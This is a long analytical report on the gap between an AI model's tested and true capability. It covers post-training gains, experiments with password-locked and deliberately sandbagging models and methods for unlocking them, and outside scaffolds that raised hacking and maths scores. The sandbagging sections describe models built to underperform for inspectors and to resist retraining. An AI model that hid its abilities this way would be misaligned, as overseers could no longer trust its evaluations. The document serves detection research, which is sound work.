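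Moonshot noticed that its model's ability to exploit software flaws grew steadily as it scaled up post-training. To make the published version worse at hacking, it removed security-related material from the intermediate stage. On Moonshot's own test of writing working attacks, a version trained with the material solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the version for publication solved 81.0% (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

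TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the release on November 5. The released version is weaker than another that Moonshot has trained. A foreign government that wanted to know what Chinese security services might be able to use would have to try to restore the missing skill by fine-tuning the weights on security tasks.

### Why some models improve so much more than others

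One explanation is that further training helps little when the developer has already trained the model extensively, and helps much more when the developer hasn't or when someone has found a new method. OpenAI had put gpt-oss through extensive reinforcement learning before the experiment. V3-Base had had no post-training, and DeepSeek applied a method that few others had used at that scale. The Qwen model in *s1* had been trained to answer questions but had little training in long reasoning. METR's results with GPT-4 fit this pattern, since OpenAI's post-training helped much more than METR's later work on scaffolds.

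This is probably right, but it is much easier to apply afterwards than in advance. In July 2026 K3 didn't look neglected, and Krywko called it top-tier. Only K3.1 Pro showed how much Moonshot had left undone. An inspector can't tell from a weight file how much computation went into post-training or whether the scores were still rising when it stopped, and needs to know both to judge whether a rival has trained its model hard.

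Someone who holds the weights can train the model a little further to get some idea of how much it could improve. Cursor's scores rose steadily throughout its reinforcement learning, which suggests that K2.5 had a lot of room for improvement. OpenAI's cybersecurity scores hardly changed. If a month of competent training on software tasks raises the 25-hour model in the opening example to 26 hours, the tester has some reason to think that the rival can't easily reach 40. If it raises the model to 33 hours and performance is still improving, the tester should assume that the rival can reach 40.

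The amount of training matters as well, and an experiment by Cursor suggests that this includes the kind of training OpenAI left out. Cursor gave copies of a smaller Qwen model three different amounts of that kind of training, using code, and then gave them all identical reinforcement learning. The copies that had learned to predict code better also benefited more from the reinforcement learning. A tester who tries only reinforcement learning could therefore see performance level off and stop too early.

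Enough further training, though, is hard to distinguish from building a new model. When the second company does 85% of the computation, it is odd to say the first company's model had the ability all along. An agreement would need to limit how much further training counts toward a model's capability, perhaps with the limit set as a share of the original computation.

The published cases also overstate how often retraining works, because companies announce the models that improved and have little reason to report fine-tuning that failed. OpenAI's study is unusual because the failure to improve the model supported releasing it.

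### Does reinforcement learning teach anything new?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it use the ones it already had. They usually test this by giving the original model many attempts at each problem and measuring pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem on 2% of attempts, its pass@1 is 2%, but its pass@64 is 73%.

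A trained model nearly always beats the original when each gets one attempt. But Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that the original often catches up as the number of attempts, *k*, grows, a result cited in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026). On this view, training made the model more reliable at finding solutions it could already find. The trained model sometimes does worse at large *k* because its attempts have become too similar.

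*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 grade-school arithmetic problems that a model with 1.5 billion weights got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved 23.5% of them with one random attempt per problem, and all 29 with 64 attempts per problem. Some of these successes may be lucky guesses, since the answers to such problems are often small whole numbers. In the same work, short training mostly taught the model to present its answers in the required format, but 2,000 further steps raised its accuracy from 30% to 41% even when the grading ignored format.

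The opposite view is that models can combine simple skills into something they could not do before. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning improves the small steps a model can sometimes manage, which opens up long solutions that were previously out of reach. This is plausible because improvements in each step compound over a long task. If a model gets each step of a ten-step task right half the time, it completes the task about once in a thousand attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 90%, the model completes the task about 35% of the time.

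*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found that most of the model's internal patterns linked to reasoning existed before training and grew stronger, but 13 seemed to appear only during training. Cursor reports that its training raised both Composer 2's average score and its best score over several attempts. Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, takes this as a sign that the model was learning new solutions. These gains don't rule out that K2.5 would have found the same solutions with more attempts.

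The two sides may be describing different tasks. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, concludes that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at what it can already do, but may produce new behavior on tasks at the edge of its ability. The survey also cites evidence that learning from a stronger model does add ability. DeepSeek found a similar pattern with a Qwen model of 32 billion weights, which reached 47% on AIME after reinforcement learning and 73% after fine-tuning on R1's solutions. A rival that can collect a better model's outputs may therefore be able to improve its own weights more than it could alone.

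Whether a model crosses a capability line set at a 50% success rate doesn't depend on which side is right about the finished model. If training raises its success rate on 40-hour tasks from 2% to 60%, the model has crossed the line, even if it could already find every solution before training.

If reinforcement learning mostly makes rare successes common, a tester can help predict what the rival could do without training anything, by running the model many times and counting the tasks it solves at least once. At AISI's price of about $85 for a run of 100 million tokens, 64 attempts at each of 100 long tasks would cost roughly $540,000. A model that solved none of the 40-hour tasks in 64 attempts would be a poor starting point for reinforcement learning on those tasks. But the rival could begin with 10-hour tasks and work up, as Cursor did when it moved its model on to harder problems during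 training. Running the original model more times would not show how far that training could go.

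## Experiments on models made to hide abilities

The developers in the last section mostly wanted their models to score well, but a rival that expects inspectors may want its model to score badly. It could swap in a weaker model, or it could train the real one to sandbag, so that it manages 25-hour tasks for the inspectors and 45-hour tasks for anyone who knows how to unlock it. The risk is greatest in an agreed inspection, because the owner has time to prepare the copy. A thief is more likely to get a model that its owner was using for real work. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) compares this kind of deception to Volkswagen hiding its cars' high emissions.

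A developer can even choose what score a model gets. In *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a small open-weight model to reach requested scores on a multiple-choice reasoning test, and it missed the targets by only 1.9 points on average. At very low scores, the model gave the same answer letter in up to 97% of its new mistakes. Correcting for that kind of bias recovered 52% to 59% of the lost accuracy. But on tasks that involved calling software tools, the mistakes closely resembled those of a naturally weaker model, so inspectors can't count on strange mistakes to reveal sandbagging.

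To find out how much of a hidden ability testers can recover, researchers build models that have one. The builders can switch the ability back on, so they know how strong it is.

### Password-locked models

A password-locked model performs well when the prompt contains a password and otherwise answers like a much weaker model. Greenblatt and colleagues locked models with about seven billion weights on programming, mathematics, finding faults in programs, and multiple-choice knowledge questions. They then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password.

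For tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single correct solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 solutions were not much better than four. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single letter gives the model little to learn from. Training on one locked subject often unlocked others, even when the subjects had different passwords. Examples from a subject that had never been locked helped much less.

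The quality of the examples also mattered. When the example solutions came from a weaker model, the locked model became better than that model but often remained far below its own performance with the password.

The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which recovered most of the ability in programming and fault-finding. It did worse in mathematics, where the locked model's answers were so poor that few earned a reward. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) later built models that resisted reinforcement learning by withholding good attempts, but fine-tuning on ordinary worked examples quickly recovered the ability.

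*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared several recovery methods on locked models. Both prompting and fine-tuning recovered hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning did so on a programming task. Steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it runs, failed, according to the summary in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026). *The Elicitation Game* recommended fine-tuning.

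### One team against ten models

In those experiments, the testers knew that the models were hiding something, which real inspectors wouldn't know. In December 2025, AISI, Anthropic and the American research group FAR.AI published a more realistic test, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team built ten models, five for a practice game and five for the final. Another team of three or four people had to work out which models were sandbagging, and on which tests.

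In the practice game, the testers caught one of two sandbagging models and cleared all three honest ones. For the final game, the builders made the two sandbagging models imitate a real, smaller model. They also gave some models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the testers.

The testers had the weights throughout. For the first 160 person-hours they could read the models' answers, try different prompts and study internal activity, but they couldn't train the models. They then had another 80 person-hours in which they could. The table gives their estimated probability that each model was sandbagging.

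| Model | Truth | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on most of the tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags only on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

They judged one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Before training, they were confident that Cedar was the only one of the five that anyone should deploy. (The game's rules rewarded confident answers, so the testers probably exaggerated their probabilities.)

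Cedar's mistakes looked natural because they resembled those of a real model. Yew was a small honest model with extra layers that did nothing, so the testers expected more from a model of its apparent size and found its ordinary failures suspicious. An inspector who already suspects the rival could easily make the same error.

The testers' probes for deception gave higher readings on Cedar across many tests. But double negatives also set off the probes in other models, and the testers didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them.

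Fine-tuning Cedar on one correct solution, written by a stronger model, raised its scores above the level it reached with its password. The testers ran out of time to do the same for Oak on the hacking challenges. They trained it on other tasks instead, saw no improvement on hacking, and became less suspicious of Oak. When Taylor and colleagues later trained Oak on a solved hacking challenge, its score rose by 35 points, compared with 13 points when it was given the password.

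Training also raised the scores of some models that hadn't been made to hide abilities, including Baobab's by 10 points on a set of difficult science questions. A higher score after training therefore doesn't prove that anyone hid anything. This would be a serious problem for a state that wanted to accuse its rival of cheating, but less of one for a state that only needs to know whether the model can do 40-hour tasks, because it can use the higher score whatever the cause.

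### How much the weights help

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, measured how much a tester gains from being able to alter the model. They started with a version of Meta's Llama 3 with eight billion weights and applied eight methods that are supposed to erase knowledge of dangerous biology. The model's score on a multiple-choice test of this knowledge fell from 70% to an average of 28%, little better than guessing.

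The researchers then tried to bring the score back up. For each erased model, they took the best result from five methods that change only the prompt and the best from six that change the model's weights or internal activity. On average, the best prompting method raised the score to 32%, and the best change to the model raised it to 61%. For one of the most successful erasure methods, prompting raised the score only from 26% to 28%, so a tester who could only send questions would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Changing that model raised its score to 66%.

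Some of the fine-tuning used biology papers, so it may have retaught the model part of what it had lost. But 16 steps of fine-tuning were enough to undo the leading erasure methods. A rival could fine-tune the model in the same way after the inspectors leave, so the restored score is still the relevant one.

Access to the weights also allows less demanding techniques, though not all of them have worked consistently. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) found that adding random noise to the weights often improved a sandbagging model's score before making it worse. On AISI's models, the effect was much weaker and also appeared when the models weren't sandbagging. Le and colleagues found that noise recovered at most 3% of the hidden performance in the password-locked models they tested.

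### Editing a model's internal activity

In August 2026 Le and colleagues showed that the 2025 conclusion against steering had been too broad. They recorded each layer's outputs when a locked model answered honestly and when it sandbagged, and found the direction in which the two sets differed most on average. Steering usually adds a fixed amount in such a direction, but Le and colleagues instead set the model's position along it to the average from the honest runs.

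In one small Qwen model, the position was about −28 when the model was sandbagging and +68 when it was honest. The answers stayed bad until the position had moved about 60% of the way to the honest value, then improved sharply. Moving it to zero recovered at most a third of the hidden performance, while moving it all the way recovered nearly all of it. Steering can therefore look useless when the push is too small.

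On eleven password-locked models of 1.5 to 32 billion weights, the edit recovered 94% to 101% of the gap between the locked and unlocked scores on multiple-choice questions. Fine-tuning did about as well. On three of the models that *The Elicitation Game* published, the edit recovered 99%, 94% and 44% of the gap.

The programming results were less clear. The edit recovered at least 92% of the gap on three models specialized in programming but only 39% on a general one. Le and colleagues built these models themselves and don't know whether the edit would work on a harder programming lock. Their results therefore overturn the 2025 conclusion for multiple-choice questions but only weaken it for programming.

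*A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, by the same three researchers (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026), explains why it matters where the edit is made. In their account, early layers encode that the model should underperform, and a later layer uses this information to determine the answer. An edit works if it is made between the two. Editing a single layer was enough in 28 of 33 runs.

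An inspector would have difficulty getting the honest recordings, which Le and colleagues made with the password. They needed only two to five pairs of recordings, which could come from a harmless subject. An edit based on recordings from school science questions recovered about 90% of the hidden performance on hazardous knowledge. Without any help from the password, the edit recovered only about 28%. Telling the model to answer badly and recording the difference doesn't solve the problem either, because an edit made that way recovered almost nothing from a model fine-tuned to sandbag.

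The edit also failed on circuit-broken models, a harder type that has been further trained so that its internal activity is disrupted whenever the password is missing. Tan and colleagues unlocked these with another method, which inserts the internal traces that the password would have left. They proved that this gives the same answers as typing the password, so its success was expected. But traces of a wrong password worked equally well if it had the same punctuation around it. These locks were poorly made, and a careful developer might make a stricter one.

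*Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, Dartmouth College, November 2026) tests a way to recover hidden abilities without the password. When a model sandbags, some of its attention heads, the parts that move information between words, work less closely with the rest of their group. Switching off the most affected heads recovered part of the hidden performance in four models that had been told to underperform. It lowered performance by at most 1.25 points when the models were not sandbagging.

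The researchers then adjusted the selected heads with a small amount of training and tested this method on two password-locked models from *The Elicitation Game*. Both reached about 52% accuracy. Putting five worked examples in the prompt gave 58% on one and 51% on the other, so for an inspector without the password, the more complicated method had no clear advantage over a good prompt.

Full fine-tuning reached only 28% and 18% on the same two models, which seems to contradict the earlier studies. The likely reason is the choice of training examples. Niyigaba and colleagues used a small number, drawn from a general-knowledge test, but these models hide knowledge of hazardous subjects. Oak had also stayed locked when the testers trained it on the wrong tasks. An inspector who fine-tunes on convenient examples could get a low score and be wrongly reassured.

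### Where correct examples come from

Testers may not have the right examples. In the opening scenario, engineers have already completed the 40-hour tasks, but their finished programs don't show the thousands of steps a model would take to write them. Taylor and colleagues also warn that examples written by a different model could disrupt a reasoning model's own way of working. For open-ended research, or for abilities beyond those of any person or model the testers can use, there may be no correct examples.

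*Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, offers a partial solution. The researchers had only weaker models as supervisors, to supply example solutions and judge answers in competition mathematics, graduate-level science and competitive programming. When the supervisor was moderately weaker than the sandbagging model, fine-tuning on its imperfect solutions recovered nearly all of the hidden ability. When it was much weaker, they had to add reinforcement learning after the fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning alone nearly always taught the model to exploit the supervisor's poor judgment instead of solving the problems.

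The training worked only if the model couldn't tell it from later use. Otherwise the model could do well in training and go back to sandbagging afterwards. An inspector with the weights has some control over this, because they write both the training tasks and the test and can make them look alike. But The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models* notes that this study used short, single-step tasks. A model working for many hours has far more chances to fail in ways that look like honest mistakes, such as reading the wrong file.

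### Would a real case be harder?

The test models may be unusually easy to unlock. Researchers locked most of them with a little fine-tuning at the end of training, which more fine-tuning can undo. In a small experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock, though still only a small number. A model that sandbags for reasons of its own might also adapt to attempts to unlock it, unlike a model with a simple password lock. But it might have to reason about when to fail, and testers could perhaps catch it by reading that reasoning.

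A state would have advantages that the builders of these models lacked. Taylor and colleagues didn't let their builders train models to defeat tools that read internal activity. A state could do that, and could also try every published recovery method on its model before inspectors arrived. Greenblatt and colleagues say their work doesn't cover developers who deliberately hide abilities from auditors and might add defenses against fine-tuning.

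The evidence on such defenses is mixed. In Che and colleagues' experiments, the erasure method that best resisted tampering held the recovered score to 36%, but it left the model often struggling to write fluently, which an inspector would notice. The circuit-broken model that Le and colleagues built is more worrying. It kept nearly all of its accuracy when given the password, but without the password even fine-tuning recovered no more than 19% of the gap. Niyigaba and colleagues had more success fine-tuning one of the circuit-broken models from *The Elicitation Game*, which reached 58% accuracy, but a second reached only 29%.

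## Released models that later did better than their first tests

After a model is released, people outside the company that built it try to improve its performance, and some report scores far above the first published ones. Goemans and colleagues, who doubt that developers usually find the best scaffold first, cite one such result, from the startup Poetiq. These reports are weaker evidence than planned experiments because the people reporting them usually wanted a high score, several of them sell the system that achieved it, and some of the most quoted figures compare two different models.

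### What outsiders reported

In April 2024 Meta released CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests, and concluded that language models were far from doing well on it. Two months later Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero team, raised the top score on one group of tasks from 0.05 to 1.00, where 1 is a complete pass. Each task involved a short program with a buffer overflow, a flaw that lets an overlong input overwrite memory. Meta had required models to reply immediately with an input that exploits the flaw, without any written reasoning. Google's scaffold, Naptime, gave the models a code browser, a debugger and a way to run short programs, with up to 16 steps per attempt.

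Google then developed Naptime into Big Sleep. By November 2024, Big Sleep had found an unreported flaw in the database SQLite while running on Gemini 1.5 Pro, as Willison notes in *From Naptime to Big Sleep*. That June, the same model had scored 0.01 on the buffer-overflow tasks with Meta's prompt.

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI abilities, reported a similar jump that December. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) solved 95% of InterCode-CTF, a set of high-school-level find-the-flag challenges, compared with 29% and 40% in earlier studies.

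The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets six new problems each year and requires full proofs. In 2025 MathArena, a project that tests models on new competitions, had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 32 solutions to each problem and choose the best. The model scored 31.6%. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) had the same model write a solution, then list and correct the errors in it until it passed five checks. With this method the model solved five of the six problems, scoring about 85.7%.

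OpenAI's safety report *GPT-5*, released with the model in August 2025, rated it about level with the older o3 at hacking. A week later, de Moor and Ziegler (2025) reported in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* that GPT-5 had raised the pass rate of their company's automated hacking agents from 55% to 79%. In live trials, the agents broke into nearly twice as many targets in the same time with GPT-5. In OpenAI's report, another of its products, ChatGPT agent, succeeded in one of 30 attempts at a simulated break-in, after failing all 16 attempts in its own first tests a few weeks earlier.

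Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and Poetiq's result on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark came two days later. The benchmark consists of visual puzzles in which the solver must work out a hidden rule from a few examples. Poetiq's scaffold has the model propose a solution, check it and revise it in a loop. ARC Prize (2025), which runs the benchmark, confirmed that the scaffold raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%.

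In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, including a 17-year-old one that gives an attacker full control of a machine running the FreeBSD operating system. Within two days, Fort reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that all eight cheap models tested, most of them open-weight, had spotted the same flaw. Fort is chief scientist of AISLE, which has its own system for finding flaws.

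In July 2026, the security company Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol on current software and phones. According to its report, *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the older GPT-5.5 had also identified the most severe flaws found.

| Model and test | First result | Later result | What changed | Time between | Who reported it | Same model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, buffer overflows | 0.05 | 1.00 | Tools, 16 steps, 10 attempts | 2 months | Google, which built the scaffold | Yes |
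| Gemini 1.5 Pro, finding flaws | 0.01 on buffer overflows | Unknown flaw in SQLite | Tools and a real target | 5 months | Google, about its own model | Yes, but on another task |
| InterCode-CTF | 29% and 40% | 95% | Scaffold, tools, 5 attempts | 9 and 14 months | Palisade, which warns about AI risks | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, IMO 2025 | 31.6% | 85.7% | Repeated checking and correction | Under a month | The method's inventors | Yes |
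| ChatGPT agent, simulated break-in | 0 of 16 | 1 of 30 | More attempts | 3 weeks | OpenAI, about its own product | Yes |
| GPT-5, hacking | Level with o3 | 79%, against 55% | XBOW's agents | 1 week | XBOW, which sells the agents | No, the 55% came from other models |
| Gemini 3 Pro, ARC-AGI-2 | 31% | 54% | Poetiq's scaffold | 2 days | Poetiq, with a check by ARC Prize | Yes |
| Small models, FreeBSD flaw | None | 8 of 8 found it | Tester isolated the code | None | AISLE, which has a rival system | No first result |
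| GPT-5.5, flaws in real products | None on these targets | Found the worst flaws | New and harder test | 3 months | Irregular, working with OpenAI | Yes |

### Comparisons between different models

The 29% on InterCode-CTF was Gemini 1.0's score, and the 40% was GPT-4's. Palisade got its 95% with GPT-4o, using o1-preview, a stronger reasoning model, to write the plans. Palisade also left out 15 of the 100 tasks, mostly because they needed web pages that no longer existed.

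The paper also has results for GPT-4o alone, which show a large gain, though a smaller one than the headline result. The original scaffold allows 10 actions per task and cuts each reply from the computer to 500 characters. There, GPT-4o solved 26 of the remaining 85 tasks with one attempt at each and 43 with ten. In Palisade's scaffold, with GPT-4o also doing the planning, it solved 79 with five attempts.

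XBOW's headline is more misleading. The 55% came from its agents running on a mixture of Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini, and the 79% from the same agents running on GPT-5. Showing an elicitation gap would require testing the same model with different scaffolds. XBOW gives no score for GPT-5 on the same tests outside its own system.

There is still some reason to think that OpenAI's first tests missed something. OpenAI found GPT-5 no better than o3, but de Moor and Ziegler say they never had much success with o3, although they publish no score for it. Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, tested GPT-5 for the same OpenAI report and found that it solved several challenges o3 couldn't. It completed 17 of 18 easy challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. Irregular judged that it was not yet a dependable tool for attackers. Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) of Palisade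 reported in November that GPT-5 had come 25th in an elite hacking contest, ahead of 93% of the human entrants.

In OpenAI's own tests on the simulated networks, the smaller GPT-5 mini did better than the full GPT-5. OpenAI thinks this is because the full model usually ended its runs sooner. When a small model beats a larger one from the same family, testers should suspect that the larger model's score is too low.

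XBOW's later work shows how much the model matters when the scaffold stays the same. Ziegler (2026), in *GPT-5.5*, reports that GPT-5 missed 40% of the known flaws in XBOW's benchmark and GPT-5.5 missed 10%. Contests between companies can't separate the model's effect from the scaffold's, because they compare whole systems. In August 2026 AISLE said it had found six flaws in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, after OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems reported none. That result doesn't show what any one model could do in a better scaffold.

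### Leaked answers and faulty tests

A model may have seen the answers in training. Palisade asked its agent to submit InterCode-CTF answers without working on the tasks, and it got nine right, though seven were probably easy to guess. The agent also once used a web address from a different task, which suggests it had seen at least some of the benchmark. ARC Prize gives models its puzzles as grids of numbers, with no mention of colors, yet it found that Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, which matches the benchmark's color code.

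Leaked answers in the training data inflate scores, but they can't easily explain why the same model does much better in a new scaffold, because its training data was the same in both tests. A new scaffold could make leaked answers easier to recall, for example by allowing more guesses. But even if GPT-4o had simply remembered all nine of the InterCode-CTF answers, it would still have solved 70 tasks in Palisade's scaffold.

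The mathematics results are the cleanest in this respect because an outside group tested the same model with and without the added method on new problems. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro before the 2025 IMO. MathArena then tested it on a university competition held after Huang and Yang had published the code for their method. The model scored 57.7% alone and 94.5% with the method, which moved it from 92nd to 3rd in a ranking with 434 human participants.

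Designers can also adapt a scaffold to problems they have already seen. Poetiq's first scores were on public puzzles, so ARC Prize's check on puzzles it keeps off the internet was important. A later Poetiq score, 75% with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, was also on public puzzles. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* mentions the objection that the method may work only on this benchmark.

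Sometimes the test itself is faulty. CyberSecEval 2 has a second group of tasks, in which the model must crash a program by triggering a memory error. Google's headline result on these tasks was an increase from 0.24 to 0.76. Glazunov and Brand then noticed that many of the programs crashed if the input contained any character other than a letter or digit, which made those tasks far too easy. With that shortcut removed, GPT-4 Turbo's best score dropped from 0.76 to 0.55. Part of the remaining gain came from a better crash detector, which alone raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on the corrected tasks from 0.12 to 0.26 with Meta's original prompt.

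### More attempts and more money

Nearly all of the later results used more computation than the first ones. The gains are still real, because a rival could also use more computation. But if computation explains a gain, a tester could have found it by raising the computation limit, without a clever scaffold.

More computation was clearly not the main reason GPT-4 Turbo did better on the buffer-overflow tasks. It scored 0.20 with 20 attempts at Meta's prompt and 0.71 with a single attempt in Naptime. That attempt had several steps, but the model could use them only because Naptime let it run the program and see what happened. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, given 20 attempts in each set-up, improved only from 0.19 to 0.21. Glazunov and Brand think a model needs a certain level of ability to handle so many tools.

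Poetiq's case is more mixed. Its scaffold raised the cost per puzzle about 38-fold, from $0.81 to $31. Deep Think, Google's own way of giving Gemini 3 more time to think, scored 45% at about $77 per puzzle, according to TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025). On one puzzle, ARC Prize counted 96 reasoning tokens from Gemini 3 Pro and 138,000 from Deep Think. Deep Think's extra computation added 14 points, while Poetiq added 23 for less than half the price. The scaffold must have contributed something, but a good part of the gain was probably available to anyone willing to pay for more computation.

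Huang and Yang don't report their total computation, but their baseline already used a lot, since MathArena had the model write 32 solutions per problem. They argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro was held back by its limit of 32,768 reasoning tokens per answer. It nearly always reached that limit, and each further round of correction gave it a new allowance.

The number of attempts is enough to explain ChatGPT agent's single success. If its true success rate was 1 in 30, all 16 attempts in a batch would fail 58% of the time. The first result, with no successes, was therefore the more likely one even though the model could do the task.

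Higher spending can also make a new model look better than an old one. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that 21 large organizations recorded a much larger number of serious flaws after Anthropic gave selected companies access to Mythos Preview. But Anthropic also offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and with that budget earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, which several AI scanners had already examined, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

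Cheap models make large budgets more affordable. Ziegler said in CyberScoop's *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* that some of them now overtake frontier models when given more time. Half a year earlier, he said, an open model would have got lost on a long task. A tester would have been right to give up on larger budgets for such models in 2025, but that decision would no longer have held in 2026, mostly because newer models had replaced the old ones.

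### Hints that narrow the search

The eight models Fort tested had a much easier task than Mythos Preview. Fort cut out the one function that contained the FreeBSD flaw, explained what it was for, and told the models which value an attacker could control. In a real search, a model has to find that function among thousands of files. Fort acknowledges that the tests show only what the models can do after something else has narrowed the search.

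Some of the models might have flagged almost any code as vulnerable. After a reader complained, Fort tested six of them on the repaired function, three times each. Only the larger gpt-oss correctly identified it as safe every time, and three models flagged it as vulnerable every time.

Semgrep, which also sells security tools, ran the test without the hints in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). It gave five models the whole file and eight tries each to find the vulnerability. None gave a fully correct account of the FreeBSD flaw, and GPT-5.4 came closest, in two of its tries. When Semgrep showed the models only the vulnerable function, GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the flaw every time. A forum post, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overstated?*, concludes that Fort's result should not change anyone's view of Mythos.

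Fort's follow-up to the first test was a better experiment. *System Over Model* describes a simple scanner that has a cheap model write a security briefing on every file, look for flaws in the file, and then review each suspected flaw several times. Given the whole file, the smaller gpt-oss model found the FreeBSD flaw in two of three runs and the larger one found it in all three. But Fort wrote the scanner's prompts after the flaw was public, and they concentrate on memory errors, the kind of flaw that Mythos Preview had found, so the models still had some of the hint.

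But the scanner found new bugs, which no hint could have pointed to. Fort ran it on about 35,000 files of the FreeBSD kernel with GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest model at the time. It found several real bugs, one of which a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed and began fixing. All of Fort's scans and tests together cost less than $100. The scan also produced hundreds of suspected flaws, and Fort used coding assistants to check the top 30 or 40, so the results don't come from the small model alone.

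In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar, an outsider who teaches a course on such tools, repeated the experiment on about 50 FreeBSD files. Both open-weight models missed the flaw on the first full run. These misses were bad luck, since when clearbluejar repeated the failed step, Gemma 4 caught the flaw in all 17 tries and the smaller gpt-oss kept it in 11 of 14. False alarms were the larger problem, as only one of the 30 flaws Gemma reported in the first run was real. clearbluejar then had the same model check whether an attacker could reach each suspected flaw, which cut the list from 30 to 5. The check kept the famous flaw every time it was tested on it.

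Niels Provos's *Finding zero days with any model* (APNIC, 2026) describes another case in which a model found a flaw without a hint. Provos built a scaffold in which one agent keeps a journal and sends other agents to investigate. Running on GLM 5.1, a Chinese open-weight model, the scaffold found an 18-year-old flaw in a widely used software library. Its runs averaged 27 million tokens. A smaller Qwen model couldn't operate the scaffold. Provos also used Opus 4.6 to reproduce the flaw that Mythos Preview had found in the operating system OpenBSD, but this is much weaker evidence because he steered the model by hand and had added the faulty code himself in 1998.

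Some hints are fair to include in a test. Glazunov and Brand added one sentence telling the model to find and exploit a vulnerability, an instruction any attacker would give, and the score of the small Gemini 1.5 Flash rose from 0.26 to 0.72. By contrast, Fort's first test gave the models information that only someone who already knew about the flaw could have had.

These results also don't show that small models match Mythos Preview at everything. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview is about seven months ahead of the trend at building working attacks, but can't tell how much better it is at finding flaws. None of Fort's models produced Mythos Preview's method of splitting the FreeBSD attack into 15 messages.

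### Failures that nobody reports

People who try a new scaffold and gain nothing rarely write about it. Suppose 100 teams try to beat a model's published score, none of their scaffolds helps, and luck typically moves a score by 5 points. The luckiest team will still beat the published score by about 12 points, and it is the team most likely to publish. Published failures usually appear in reports of a success. Palisade mentions that a more elaborate scaffold, which explores several courses of action in parallel, did no better than its simple one. Semgrep published a negative result, but it had a commercial reason to doubt a competitor.

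Luck can't explain the largest gains. GPT-4o's improvement of 36 tasks is far too big, and both MathArena and ARC Prize confirmed gains on problems the designers hadn't seen. The more serious bias comes from which models and tasks people choose to write about. Even if new scaffolds greatly improved only one model in fifty, the published cases could look the same as they do now. These cases show that a large gap is possible, but they are weak evidence of how common one is. METR's comparisons are better evidence of that because METR published them even though the companies' scaffolds hadn't helped.

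Some successes are also kept secret. A criminal group or intelligence agency that doubled a model's hacking ability would have strong reasons not to reveal it, and XBOW publishes its scores but sells the system. The published record therefore probably exaggerates how often a new scaffold helps and omits some of the largest gains.

### Which cases hold up

The mathematics case is the strongest, followed by Poetiq's if a tester counts the 38-fold increase in cost as part of the change. The first test was competent in both cases. GPT-4 Turbo's gain on buffer overflows and GPT-4o's on InterCode-CTF are just as real, but their first tests were poor. A state with good engineers would let a model reason and see a command's full output, so it should expect to miss less of the model's capability than those testers did.

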